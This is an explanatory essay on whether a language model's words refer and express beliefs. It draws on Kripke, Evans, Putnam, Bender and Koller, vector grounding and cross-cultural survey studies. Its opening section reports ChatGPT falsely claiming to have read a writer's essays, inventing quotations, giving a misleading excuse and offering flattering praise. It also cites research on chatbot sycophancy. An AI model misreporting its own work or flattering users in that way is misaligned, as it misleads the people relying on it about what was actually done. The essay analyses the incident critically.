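# Why readers take a language model's words to refer to things and express beliefs

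## What readers ascribe to a chatbot's words

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary sentences, and people mostly read those sentences as they would read a letter. They take the names to refer to real people and places, and the statements to be true or false. Some readers also suppose that the program is thinking about those people and places, or that it believes what it writes. Philosophers disagree about which of these suppositions are correct for text from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and some hold that such text has no meaning at all. Psychologists study why readers make these suppositions. Both groups use the concepts of reference, aboutness, intention and belief, which are much older than the technology.

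### The Guinzburg exchange and Klein's camps

In June 2025 the essayist Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published a conversation with ChatGPT as unedited screenshots in *Diabolus Ex Machina*. She had asked for help choosing several of her essays to link in a query letter to a literary agent. Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić (2026) analyse the conversation at length in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*.

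The exchange began with an invitation from ChatGPT to send the pieces so that it could help her pick the strongest. When she asked how it would know, the reply was "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would," followed by a list of qualities such as voice, craft and structure. She sent a link to an essay on the publishing site Medium, and the response described the piece as "stunning" and its author's emotional clarity as "unflinching". After she sent several more links, a message described the selection as "already a fantastic spread" and included an unrequested offer to draft a paragraph of the letter.

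Guinzburg then became suspicious because the comments on her latest essay had left out Madonna and Instagram, and she asked whether ChatGPT was actually reading the pieces. It answered yes, "every word", and gave as evidence a line about Madonna and a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". Guinzburg replied that she had not written those lines. ChatGPT then produced an apology and the explanation that it could usually read Medium posts, but that Substack was more restricted, so it had never seen the passages on Madonna and Instagram. This was also misleading because, according to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT had not read the Medium essays either.

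Later that year Ezra Klein, a columnist at the *New York Times*, described a more useful session with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. He needed a camp for his children on two odd days, and the camps he had used before were closed. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, "all of them real", and he enrolled the children in one. Stone and Stojnić, who quote the passage, focus on the word "real". Klein had matched the names in the output with actual camps, and when he enrolled his children he found that one of those camps suited his needs, as the output had conveyed. He also wrote that GPT-5 "found" the camps, but Stone and Stojnić give the verb little weight, since people also say that a test found something.

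Klein was satisfied and Guinzburg was appalled, but both read the text in the same way. Guinzburg objected that the quoted lines were not in her essay, which she could do only because she took the reply to be about her essay. If she had taken it as a string of characters with no subject, she would have had nothing to contradict.

### Four attributions

Readers can ascribe at least four different things when they read a chatbot's answer in this way:

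- The words refer. In the sentence that praised the first essay, "it" picks out the essay; in Klein's list, each name picks out a camp.
- The sentence is true or false. The assurance that ChatGPT was reading every word was false.
- The system itself refers. ChatGPT, and not just the sentence it produced, singles out the essay as the thing under discussion.
- The system believes what the sentence states. ChatGPT takes the essay to be stunning, or takes itself to have read it.

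Klein's report commits him to the view that the words refer to things and the sentences are true, but not to any view about GPT-5's own thoughts. He could have checked the list of camps as he would a printed directory, by looking for the places named.

Some readers deliberately ascribe meaning to a chatbot's words without ascribing intentions to the chatbot. In *LLMs*, a newsletter post about the Guinzburg exchange, Gary Marcus wrote of "lie after lie" but then withdrew the word "lie", because language models do not really have intentions, although much of what they produce is untrue. His position is consistent, since a sentence must mean something to be untrue, but a lie also requires someone who intends to deceive. The distinction is hard to maintain, though. Elsewhere in the post, Marcus wrote that the chatbot "pretended" to read the links, and pretending requires an intention too.

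A liar does not believe what he says. So a reader who seriously accuses ChatGPT of lying about the essays denies that it believed the sentence "I am actually reading them", but assumes that it knew it had not read them and wanted her to think it had. Marcus also denies that ChatGPT believed the sentence, but on his account it was putting words together in context and had no hidden knowledge.

The biologist Richard Dawkins went much further than Klein. In essays of May 2026, he described giving the text of a novel he was writing to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. As James Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Dawkins found Claude's understanding of the novel so subtle that he declared the system conscious. Understanding a novel involves having thoughts about it, so Dawkins was ascribing thoughts to the system as well as meaning to its words. By calling it conscious, he ascribed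 something further, and philosophers dispute whether a thing could have thoughts about the world without being conscious. Gleick thinks Dawkins was fooled. Yet the line under Gleick's own headline includes the warning that the chatbot "is lying to you", which, read strictly, ascribes a deceitful mind to it.

Engineers, too, treat the output as something that can be true or false. Stone and Stojnić point to an influential 2022 paper on training chatbots, in which Long Ouyang and colleagues say they want language models to be honest and explain that an honest model should not fabricate information. This standard makes sense only if output can be false. The same is true of "hallucination", the field's name for plausible but incorrect supporting detail, such as the invented lines about Instagram. Anyone who faults ChatGPT for citing a passage that does not exist accepts that the citation could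 have referred to a real one.

These observations describe how people talk, but don't settle whether they are right to talk that way. Someone who thinks machine text is meaningless can instead say that strings of characters led a reader to form false expectations. The greater length of this description doesn't show that it is wrong.

### Reference, aboutness and belief

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, such as between "Madrid" and the city. In 1977, the philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished two kinds. Semantic reference is what a word picks out in the language, given the circumstances in which someone uses it. Speaker reference is what the person using the word means to pick out, which is usually the same thing.

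Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. His watch reads four, so he points at Room 9, which he thinks is Mary's, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane, at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. On Stone and Stojnić's reading, the doctor's "she" referred to Jane although he had Mary in mind. Other philosophers would give the speaker's intention a larger role in determining whom "she" refers to. Either way, the example clarifies the difference between saying that ChatGPT's words refer and saying that ChatGPT refers. The second claim credits the system with something like the doctor's having Mary in mind.

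Thoughts, like words, can be about things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* opens with the example of someone thinking about a piano: something in the thought picks out a piano. Similarly, a belief that it is raining is about the weather, and regret is about something past. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which is confusing because in everyday English an intentional act is one done on purpose. The philosophical term comes from the Latin verb *tendere* and the picture of a mind aimed at its object as a bow aims an arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention to do something is only one of many mental states that are about something; beliefs, hopes and fears are too. A man who is afraid of the dog behind a fence has a fear about the dog, though he did not decide to have it. Two disputes about chatbots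 are therefore easy to confuse: whether words need a purpose behind them to mean anything, and whether any state inside the machine is about anything.

A thought can be about something that does not exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, although Cleopatra could not kiss Caesar unless he existed. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, later observed that the thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not. Reference to a real thing is stricter, because "Madrid" can refer to a city only if the city exists. Guinzburg could think about the invented quotation on Instagram, and deny having written it, even though there was no such line to refer to. When Klein established that his camps were real, he was testing whether their names referred, which had no bearing on whether GPT-5 had any thoughts about camps.

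Words, pictures and signposts seem to depend on minds to be about anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sound becomes a word when the intentions of a speaker, or perhaps of a community of speakers, give it meaning. A program without intentions produces no meaningful words if each use of a word needs its own speaker with an intention, but it may produce them if a community's established practice is enough.

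A belief is a mental state made up of an attitude and a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. The content is what follows "that", and it is true if Jospin is a Socialist and false if not. The attitude is taking the content to be true, as opposed to wishing for it or dreading it. Ava can hold this belief without ever having seen Jospin in person.

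A person can also believe something about an object under one name but not under another, so knowing which object her words refer to is not enough to know what she believes about it. Suppose Ava sees the planet Venus in the evening, knows it by its old name Hesperus, and believes that Hesperus is shining. She has also heard the name Phosphorus but wrongly thinks it belongs to another planet. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, although both names refer to Venus.

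A sentence also does not reveal what its speaker believes. An actor speaks lines without believing them. In another example from Stone and Stojnić, a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae slips and says "rats". The sentence is false, but the speaker's belief about cats is still true. So the words "it's a stunning piece" could be meaningful, and even a fair verdict on Guinzburg's essay, without ChatGPT having any opinion of it. A reader who credits ChatGPT with the belief has to suppose that it has a state with that content and takes that content to be true.

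### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the account of its making has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. What the network learns is a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones:

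P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a language model might give "be" the highest probability. To write, the system selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A component called attention lets the network relate tokens to one another, such as "it" and "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". In the second stage, post-training, developers train the network further on sample conversations and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

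This partly explains what happened to Guinzburg. A system can connect "it" with an essay mentioned earlier in the conversation without having opened the essay, because the connection is between words. Praise is likely to follow when a writer shares her work, and post-training can make it more likely. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 findings by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that many chatbots give warmer feedback on work the user has a stake in, and that human raters often prefer a convincing reply that supports their mistake to one that corrects it.

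A network that learned by predicting text may have acquired other capacities along the way, and researchers have to look for them in the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot refer to anything or believe anything because it only predicts tokens. The inference fails because post-training also shapes the system, and because a training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does. But since a system can produce fluent text by prediction, its fluent comments on an essay are no evidence that it has opened the essay.

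The systems of 2026 also do more than continue a text. Many can search the web, open documents, take in images and act through other software, and some work through intermediate steps before giving a visible answer. In 2025, Marcus acknowledged that a newer model such as OpenAI's o3, which could open web links to some degree, might have done better with the essays. The failure Guinzburg recorded therefore partly reflects the systems available at the time. But a reader who sees only the sentence "I have read your essay" still cannot tell whether the system retrieved the essay.

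### Why people make the attributions, and whether they are correct

Millière and Buckner introduce the debate over meaning by asking whether people merely project meaning onto meaningless strings because the strings resemble human sentences. They are asking both whether people respond to the resemblance and whether the strings are meaningless, and these questions can have different answers.

Someone who finds marks that spell "Spain" in the sand will read them as the name of a country, and for the same reason, whether a child scratched them or a wave happened to leave them. If Stone and Stojnić are right that marks left by a wave are not words of any language, she is correct in the first case and mistaken in the second. Even a complete explanation of why she reads the marks this way would not show which case she is in. Similarly, finding that people credit chatbots with meaning out of habit,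 or because of the ELIZA effect (the long-known tendency to overrate conversing programs), would not show that the words lack meaning. Proving that the words refer would also not explain why people had already assumed that they do.

To learn why people make an attribution, and how many of them do, researchers have to vary what readers see or know about a text and record how they respond. Klein, Guinzburg and Dawkins are professional writers describing sessions they found memorable, so their reports show that readers can make these attributions but can't establish why or how often they make each one. Whether an attribution is correct is a separate question, and answering it takes both philosophical argument about what reference and belief require and facts about whether a given system meets those requirements.

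## Causal contact with the thing named

Sceptics about machine text usually begin with the system's isolation. A network that has learned only from text has never visited Madrid or eaten an apple, so it is hard to see what could connect its words "Madrid" and "apple" with the city and the fruit. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A word refers to a thing only if a suitable chain of causes connects the use of the word with the thing.
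2. No such chain connects the output of a text-trained language model with the things its words seem to name.
3. Therefore the model's words do not refer to those things.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one. Most critics accept that reference needs a causal link and argue that the model has one, because people in contact with the world wrote the texts it learned from. Others doubt that meaning depends on such links.

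### The ant and the octopus

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail across the sand happens to form a picture of Winston Churchill. Few people would accept that the ant had referred to Churchill, because he played no part in how the picture came about. The sceptic's first premise is what Putnam called the "causal constraint", that a term does not refer to an object without an appropriate causal connection to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* uses the ant to explain this constraint.

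Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe ants at a picnic whose paths spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has made a mistake, since Kurt Gödel, not Giuseppe Peano, proved the theorem, but the ants have not, because they have not said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

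In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on two people on land. It comes to use the word "coconut" just as they do, and then has to work out which of several objects is a coconut. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) explains that the octopus's skill with the word doesn't help. Knowing which other words tend to occur near "coconut" doesn't help either, because the octopus has never encountered the things those words stand for.

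The octopus shows that a learner can lack something important however well it handles words, but this is not quite the sceptic's conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn what words mean from their form alone, and did not directly consider whether its words might have meaning anyway. A person's word can have a meaning that she has not fully learned. In another of Putnam's examples, an English speaker cannot tell an elm from a beech. She would fail the octopus's test for both trees. Yet if she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that she uses the word for whatever tree the experts use it for.

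### A chain from speaker to speaker

The octopus's test would be a fair test of reference under one older theory, which philosophers associate with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this theory, a speaker attaches a description to each name, and the name refers to whatever fits the description, so someone with no accurate description could not refer.

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) explains what a name refers to by the history of its use, rather than by a description the speaker has in mind. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who use the name with others, and the name spreads along what Kripke calls a chain. A man who once overheard the name "Richard Feynman" in a market can use it to refer to Feynman, even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist and couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. The view that reference depends partly on such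 facts outside the speaker's knowledge is called externalism.

Mandelkern and Linzen use Luke to show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. Suppose all he has ever read about Peano is a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel instead. If names referred to whatever fits the speaker's description, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel, but it is plainly a false statement about Peano. Luke could not have recognized Peano, but his use of the name goes back through the article, and the writers before it, to Peano himself.

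Now suppose a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. The sceptic's second premise treats the training text as bare strings of characters. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have "histories of referential use", and that a word's history can fix what it refers to even if the user knows nothing about that history. They do not claim to have proved that the model's word "Peano" refers. That depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community in the relevant sense. They offer modest evidence that it does, which is that it takes part in conversation in apparently ordinary ways.

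Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, the sentence about Peano. They expect most people to agree that he refers to Peano, and surveys can test this kind of prediction. The case gives good reason to think that a speaker can refer without ever having sensed anything outside a screen. But Izzy has a human mind, so a sceptic can accept that he refers to Peano and still doubt that a language model does.

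Kripke also held that a person who picks up a name joins the chain only if he intends to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has not joined the chain that leads to the emperor. A machine without intentions seems unable to meet this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and argues that their words can refer anyway.

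Koch reads Kripke's condition as a way to secure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. In people, an intention formed when they first learn the name secures this continuity. Afterwards they use the name without thinking about it, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. In a language model, he argues, training secures the continuity by adjusting the network until it uses words as the training texts do, and a system without intentions cannot decide to deviate. Koch extends the conclusion to words for kinds of thing, such as "water", "tiger" and "money", which he thinks people also introduce through examples and then pass on.

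Training does secure continuity in how a model uses words, but this may not always be continuity of reference, because the same training also lets models produce realistic titles for papers that no one has written. Koch's argument is strongest for names that occur often in the training text and belong to one thing. It also works only if a mechanism can replace the intention, which some philosophers deny. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that their objection would stand even if a model needed no direct contact with things, because it concerns missing intentions.

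### Where the information came from

The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that names sometimes change their reference without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but travellers misunderstood it and began to use it for the island. On Kripke's account the name should still refer to the mainland, since none of the travellers intended a change.

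Evans proposed that a name refers to the "dominant causal source" of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of that information has to have come from the object, but it can be false of the object, which the description theory does not allow. People's beliefs about Madagascar now come from the island, so the name refers to the island.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) adapts such ideas to machines. Their method, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, takes a theory of human reference and removes the features that are merely peculiar to humans. Evans thought of information as a set of beliefs or similar states, but Koch suggests that for a language model it could be the statistics of the words that occur around a name. A name in the model's output would then refer to the main source of the information held by the people who wrote the training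 texts.

Kripke's and Evans's accounts can disagree about the same sentence. Luke's only information about Peano is that he proved a certain theorem in 1931, but Gödel proved it and someone credited the wrong man. The name refers to Peano on Kripke's account, because the chain of uses leads to him, but it may refer to Gödel on Evans's, because Gödel is arguably the dominant source of Luke's information. Luke would then have said something true, which is awkward for anyone who shares Mandelkern and Linzen's judgement that he said something false.

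Shared names cause more trouble. "Michael Jordan" names both a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist, and most of the information people have written under the name comes from the basketball player. If a chatbot writes that Michael Jordan published a paper on statistical learning, then under a simple version of the principle this is a false statement about the basketball player. Koch's account has a similar difficulty, because the training text contains both chains and the network learns from both at once.

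The natural fix is to count only the information that bears on this use of the name. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar suggestion about "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. They cite findings by Andy Coenen and colleagues that BERT, an early language model, represents different senses of an ambiguous word in different regions of its internal space. Even without access to the model's internals, a reader can often tell from the surrounding sentences which sense is relevant. This works for the two Jordans but not for "Maria Garcia lives in Madrid" with nothing before it, which could be true of many women. A human speaker would have a particular woman in mind. Unless something in the model also picks out one woman, there may be no fact about which Maria Garcia its sentence concerns.

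### What a history leaves out

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history does not by itself determine what the word refers to. He objects to their use of Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this difference to the words' histories, since only H₂O was present when people on Earth were using theirs.

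Ostertag accepts that this explains why our word "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but he asks why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone has pointed to contained oxygen, so oxygen is as much a part of the word's history as H₂O is. An explanation has to cite a difference between the two, and there isn't one in the word's history.

Ostertag considers whether it would help to say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also use the word more loosely. A chemist who asks for a glass of water doesn't want a pure sample. Even at work, a chemist who needs warm water for a bath around a reaction means something less strict than one who is studying the effects of different isotopes. Speakers would have to defer to just the right class of expert uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can identify that class without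 mentioning what speakers believe or intend.

The objection applies to human speech as much as to machine text. Something besides history alone must have made "water" refer to H₂O, but earlier human speakers could have done it, and later users would then inherit the reference without having to establish it again. A language model might inherit it too. Ostertag's more serious challenge is therefore about what it takes to inherit a word's reference. He follows Kripke in requiring an intention to keep the reference the same. He grants that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other users.

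Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument from history covers only a narrow class of words. It suits names and kind terms, the externalists' favourite examples, but not words like "here", "us" or "democracy". "Here" normally picks out the place where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. "Us" depends on whom the speaker means to include. "Democracy" has a history of use, but in their view that history leads back to a concept and not to an object that someone could have named. Ordinary chatbot answers also use words outside the narrow class. In the verdict on Guinzburg's essay, neither "it" nor "stunning" is a name or a kind term, so even if Koch is right about names, more work is needed to show that the whole sentence says something true or false. His argument does cover the names of the summer camps on Klein's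 list.

Baggio and Murphy also disagree with externalism more generally. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that a reader of Luke's message takes it to be about Peano because of what happens in the reader's own mind. They imagine a language model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and think it obvious that its output would have no philosophical significance, however fluent and accurate it was. This case is a problem only for someone who thinks fluency is enough for reference. An externalist can agree with Baggio and Murphy about it, because the ants' marks have no history of referential use for the model to inherit.

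They still want to call some of a machine's statements false. If a chatbot wrote in a biography that Peano taught in Bologna, and the name referred to no one, the statement could not be wrong about anyone. They tentatively propose that a text can have a subject matter even if its producer doesn't refer to anything. A machine's summary of research on electrons would be about electrons because the same sentences would be about electrons if a human had written them. This would justify readers in checking the summary against the physics, but they would still need an explanation of how the words came to have that subject matter if no one used them to refer.

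Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, develops an intermediate position from Evans's later work. Evans described a naming practice as a body of information, some of it possibly false, that a community associates with a named object. On his account, producers deal with the object itself, can recognise it, and add new information about it, while consumers rely on what producers have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but people still use it to refer to him.

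Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of names. They have absorbed much of the information associated with names and can recognise, for example, that in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" the names belong to a person, a place and an organisation. But a naming practice with only consumers would get no new information about the object and would have no way to correct its mistakes. Grindrod thus concedes part of the sceptic's case, since a model that has only text relies on people to keep its words connected with the world. Grindrod leaves out Evans's requirement that a speaker intend to take part in a particular practice, so a stricter follower of Evans could deny that models are even consumers.

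### Meaning from the relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption behind the octopus test that words get their meaning by standing for things, because many meaningful expressions stand for nothing. No one has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but the phrase is easy to understand. There is no King of San Francisco, but one can reason that if there were, he would live in the Presidio, a grand old part of the city.

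Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of even a familiar word like "stamp" depends on how the concept relates to payment, letters and delivery, not on examples of stamps. Philosophers call this a word's conceptual role. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and people would know that these were stamps. Piantadosi and Hill add that the right relations let one determine what a word refers to, which conflicts with the sceptic's first premise. On their view, someone who understood the role of "stamp" could pick out a new kind of stamp without any earlier contact with one.

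Language models learn relations between words. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered key features of how colours relate to one another. This is evidence that text carries information about the structure of things outside it. Piantadosi and Hill do not conclude that models have everything people have, since the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like. In their view, reference is one optional part of a word's role.

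Piantadosi and Hill's theory works much better for "stamp" than for "Peano". Luke's conceptual role for "Peano" is roughly "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which fits Gödel rather than Peano. So Mandelkern and Linzen's best example is a problem for their theory, even though both papers oppose the sceptic. A defender of machine meaning could combine the two accounts by saying that names refer through their histories and that many general words get their meaning from their relations to other words.

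### The vector grounding problem

A system might use words with established meanings even though nothing inside it is about the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this worry with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each unfamiliar string of characters is defined only by more unfamiliar strings. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how the symbols in a computer can have meaning in themselves, and not only for the people who interpret them.

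Language models calculate with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and training places the vectors for words with similar uses close together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply Harnad's question to these vectors, asking how a vector, or the text a model computes from vectors, can be about anything outside the model, apart from what readers make of it. The closeness of the vectors for "coconut" and "palm" doesn't answer the question, because it is a relation between two items inside the model.

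Their solution has two conditions, which Rhee (2026) sets out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, drawing on a later version of the paper. First, an internal state must stand in a suitable causal relation to the thing and carry information about it. Second, some process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Grindrod illustrates function with a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. The frog can be said to have mistaken the dirt for a fly only because evolution shaped its eyes and brain for catching flies.

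A language model can meet the causal condition fairly easily, because the information can come through other people's writing, as modern knowledge of Aristotle does. The condition about function is harder to meet, because pretraining selects for predicting the next token, and a network could become good at that in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters prefer true answers, training adjusts the model to match how things are, and its states may acquire functions that concern the world. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage should make the difference, when models produced impressive text without it. But on this theory function depends on what training selected for, and a short period of training can select for something new.

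Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands language or knows what it means. They also deny that having images or a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A camera feed adds a causal link, but on their account the link contributes nothing to grounding unless the system has the function of using it to track things.

Rhee, a physicist, accepts much of this but thinks the image of a word hooking onto an object is too simple. No one can inspect another person's mind to see what a word is attached to. People judge that someone else is referring to Paris because she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that comes to them through human language. The signs people use to judge reference also help to explain why readers credit chatbots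 with it so easily, since chatbots show the same signs. But the signs are fallible, because a chatbot can distinguish an essay that doesn't exist from other essays, answer questions about it and accept corrections.

### One sentence and six links

Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "*The Ferry Accounts* ends with the sale of a boat" in six different situations. In the first, no one has written anything called *The Ferry Accounts*, but in the other five it is a real essay. The table shows whether the title refers to an essay in each situation, according to four approaches.

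| Link to the essay | Perception or action required | Chain of uses | Dominant source | Producers and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title | No | No | Usually no | No practice to join |
| Title known from reviews in the training text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a consumer |
| Title the user has just typed | No | Yes, in this conversation | Unclear | Yes, as a consumer |
| File opened by the system | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new information |
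| Photograph of the pages | Yes, if an image file counts | Yes | Yes, if the pages are legible | Yes, with new information |
| File edited through a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly as a producer |

The table leaves out the vector grounding conditions and conceptual role because they vary less from row to row. Every row after the first has some causal route from the essay to the system, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the verdict depends on whether training gave the system's states the right function. On Piantadosi and Hill's account the sentence is meaningful in every row, including the first, because a reader can infer from it that someone sold a boat.

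An invented title has no history as a name, although "ferry" and "accounts" are old words. Even if a writer happens to have an unpublished essay called *The Ferry Accounts*, the chatbot has not referred to it, just as the ant did not refer to Churchill. But under the dominant-source principle, if nearly all the details in the answer came from one real essay with a different title, the invented title might count as a garbled name for that essay.

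A system trained on reviews of the essay is in the same position as a person who mentions a book she has only heard about. The reviewers had read the essay and used the title to refer to it, so a chain of uses leads back to the essay. What they wrote about the ending also came from the essay. Someone who accepts Ostertag's point about intentions would enter "not yet shown" in this row and every row below it.

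When the user has just typed the title, the system may have no information about the essay except that this user wrote it. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name's reference from a message, although the effect lasts only for that conversation unless the message later becomes training data. On this view, the title refers to the user's essay, and the sentence about the boat is true or false of it. The dominant-source principle gives no clear answer, because the user is the source of the title but the detail about the boat being sold may come from patterns in hundreds of other stories.

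A system that opens the file and processes the words of *The Ferry Accounts* has contact with the essay itself, or at least a copy, because an essay is made of text. Reading about a mountain gives no such contact, since the text only reports on the mountain. Once the system has processed the essay, the essay's real ending can affect what the system says about it. A sceptic may reply that the system still has no contact with boats. That is a fair objection to the claim that its word "boat" refers to boats, but not to the claim that its use of the title refers to the essay.

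A photograph of the pages adds a physical connection between the system and a printed copy, through light and a camera, but it may not add useful information. A photograph of the cover alone would make that connection without showing how the essay ends.

The system might use a tool to rewrite the last paragraph, save the file and read it back to check the result. The system and the document now affect each other, and a mistake has consequences for that particular document. Being able to act on a thing does not settle whether words refer to it on every theory, though. SHRDLU, a 1968 program that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, could move virtual blocks in response to typed English, but its programmers had assigned the meanings of its words by hand. Tool use raises a harder question for Grindrod's view that models are only consumers, because a system that creates a document, titles it and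 can find it again has done much of what Evans's producers do, and people could go on to use the title.

### Borrowed names and unread essays

People can use someone else's name for a thing without having information about the thing, and vice versa. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him beyond trivialities. A person who finds an essay with its first page missing can learn everything in it without knowing its title.

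A name in an answer can also refer to one thing while the information comes from another. Suppose the user asks how *The Ferry Accounts* ends. The system opens the wrong file, an essay that ends with the sale of a boat, and answers that *The Ferry Accounts* ends that way. On Kripke's account, the title in the answer still refers to the user's essay, so the answer is false if that essay ends differently. The information is accurate, but it is about the other essay. A reader who saw only the answer could not detect the mix-up.

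In the Guinzburg exchange, ChatGPT had her links and messages but had not opened the essays. On a Kripkean view like Koch's, that is enough for ChatGPT's words to refer to a particular essay through her mention of it. But the links and messages gave ChatGPT almost nothing to base an opinion on, so sceptics and defenders of reference can agree that its praise was worthless as a review. On the defenders' view, even the replies that quoted invented lines were about her essay.

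## Whether ordinary judgements of reference follow causal history

Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Luke's message is about Peano, and that Izzy can refer to Peano from inside his chamber. Arguments about reference often rest on judgements like these. Philosophers used to consult only their own, but over the past two decades experimenters have asked students, children and online volunteers about similar stories.

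People's judgements about reference bear on why readers credit chatbots with it. If people say that someone is talking about a thing only when the right causal link connects them, a reader who credits a chatbot with reference must be assuming that it has that link. If an accurate description is enough, the reader may not be assuming anything about causal links.

### Gödel and Schmidt

Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had in fact proved it. Schmidt's friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the proof ever since. If that were so, would an ordinary speaker who uses the name "Gödel" be talking about Schmidt or about the man who got hold of the manuscript?

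On the description theory, the speaker is talking about Schmidt, who fits the only description he has. On Kripke's causal-historical theory, he is talking about Gödel, because the chain of uses of the name leads back to Gödel. Kripke thought it obvious that the speaker is not referring to Schmidt. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) observe that almost all philosophers came to share this judgement, including most of Kripke's opponents.

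Kripke's other example is the prophet Jonah. Suppose a real man lies behind the biblical legend, but he never went to Nineveh and no fish swallowed him. Nobody then fits the description, so on the description theory "Jonah" refers to no one. On the causal-historical theory, it refers to the man people invented the stories about.

### Students and seven-year-olds

Machery and colleagues gave two stories of each type, all in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. They expected the groups to differ because psychologists had found that Westerners pay more attention to causes when they classify things, and East Asians pay more attention to similarity. In one story, a student called John has been taught only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Participants chose whether John, when he uses the name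 "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit.

On the two Gödel stories, about 57% of the Rutgers students' answers were causal-historical, compared with about 32% of the Hong Kong students' answers. The Jonah stories produced no reliable difference, with about 62% at Rutgers and 66% in Hong Kong. Machery and colleagues suggest that the Jonah stories may have been too long and complicated, and that both groups may have found it uncharitable to say that a speaker was talking about no one.

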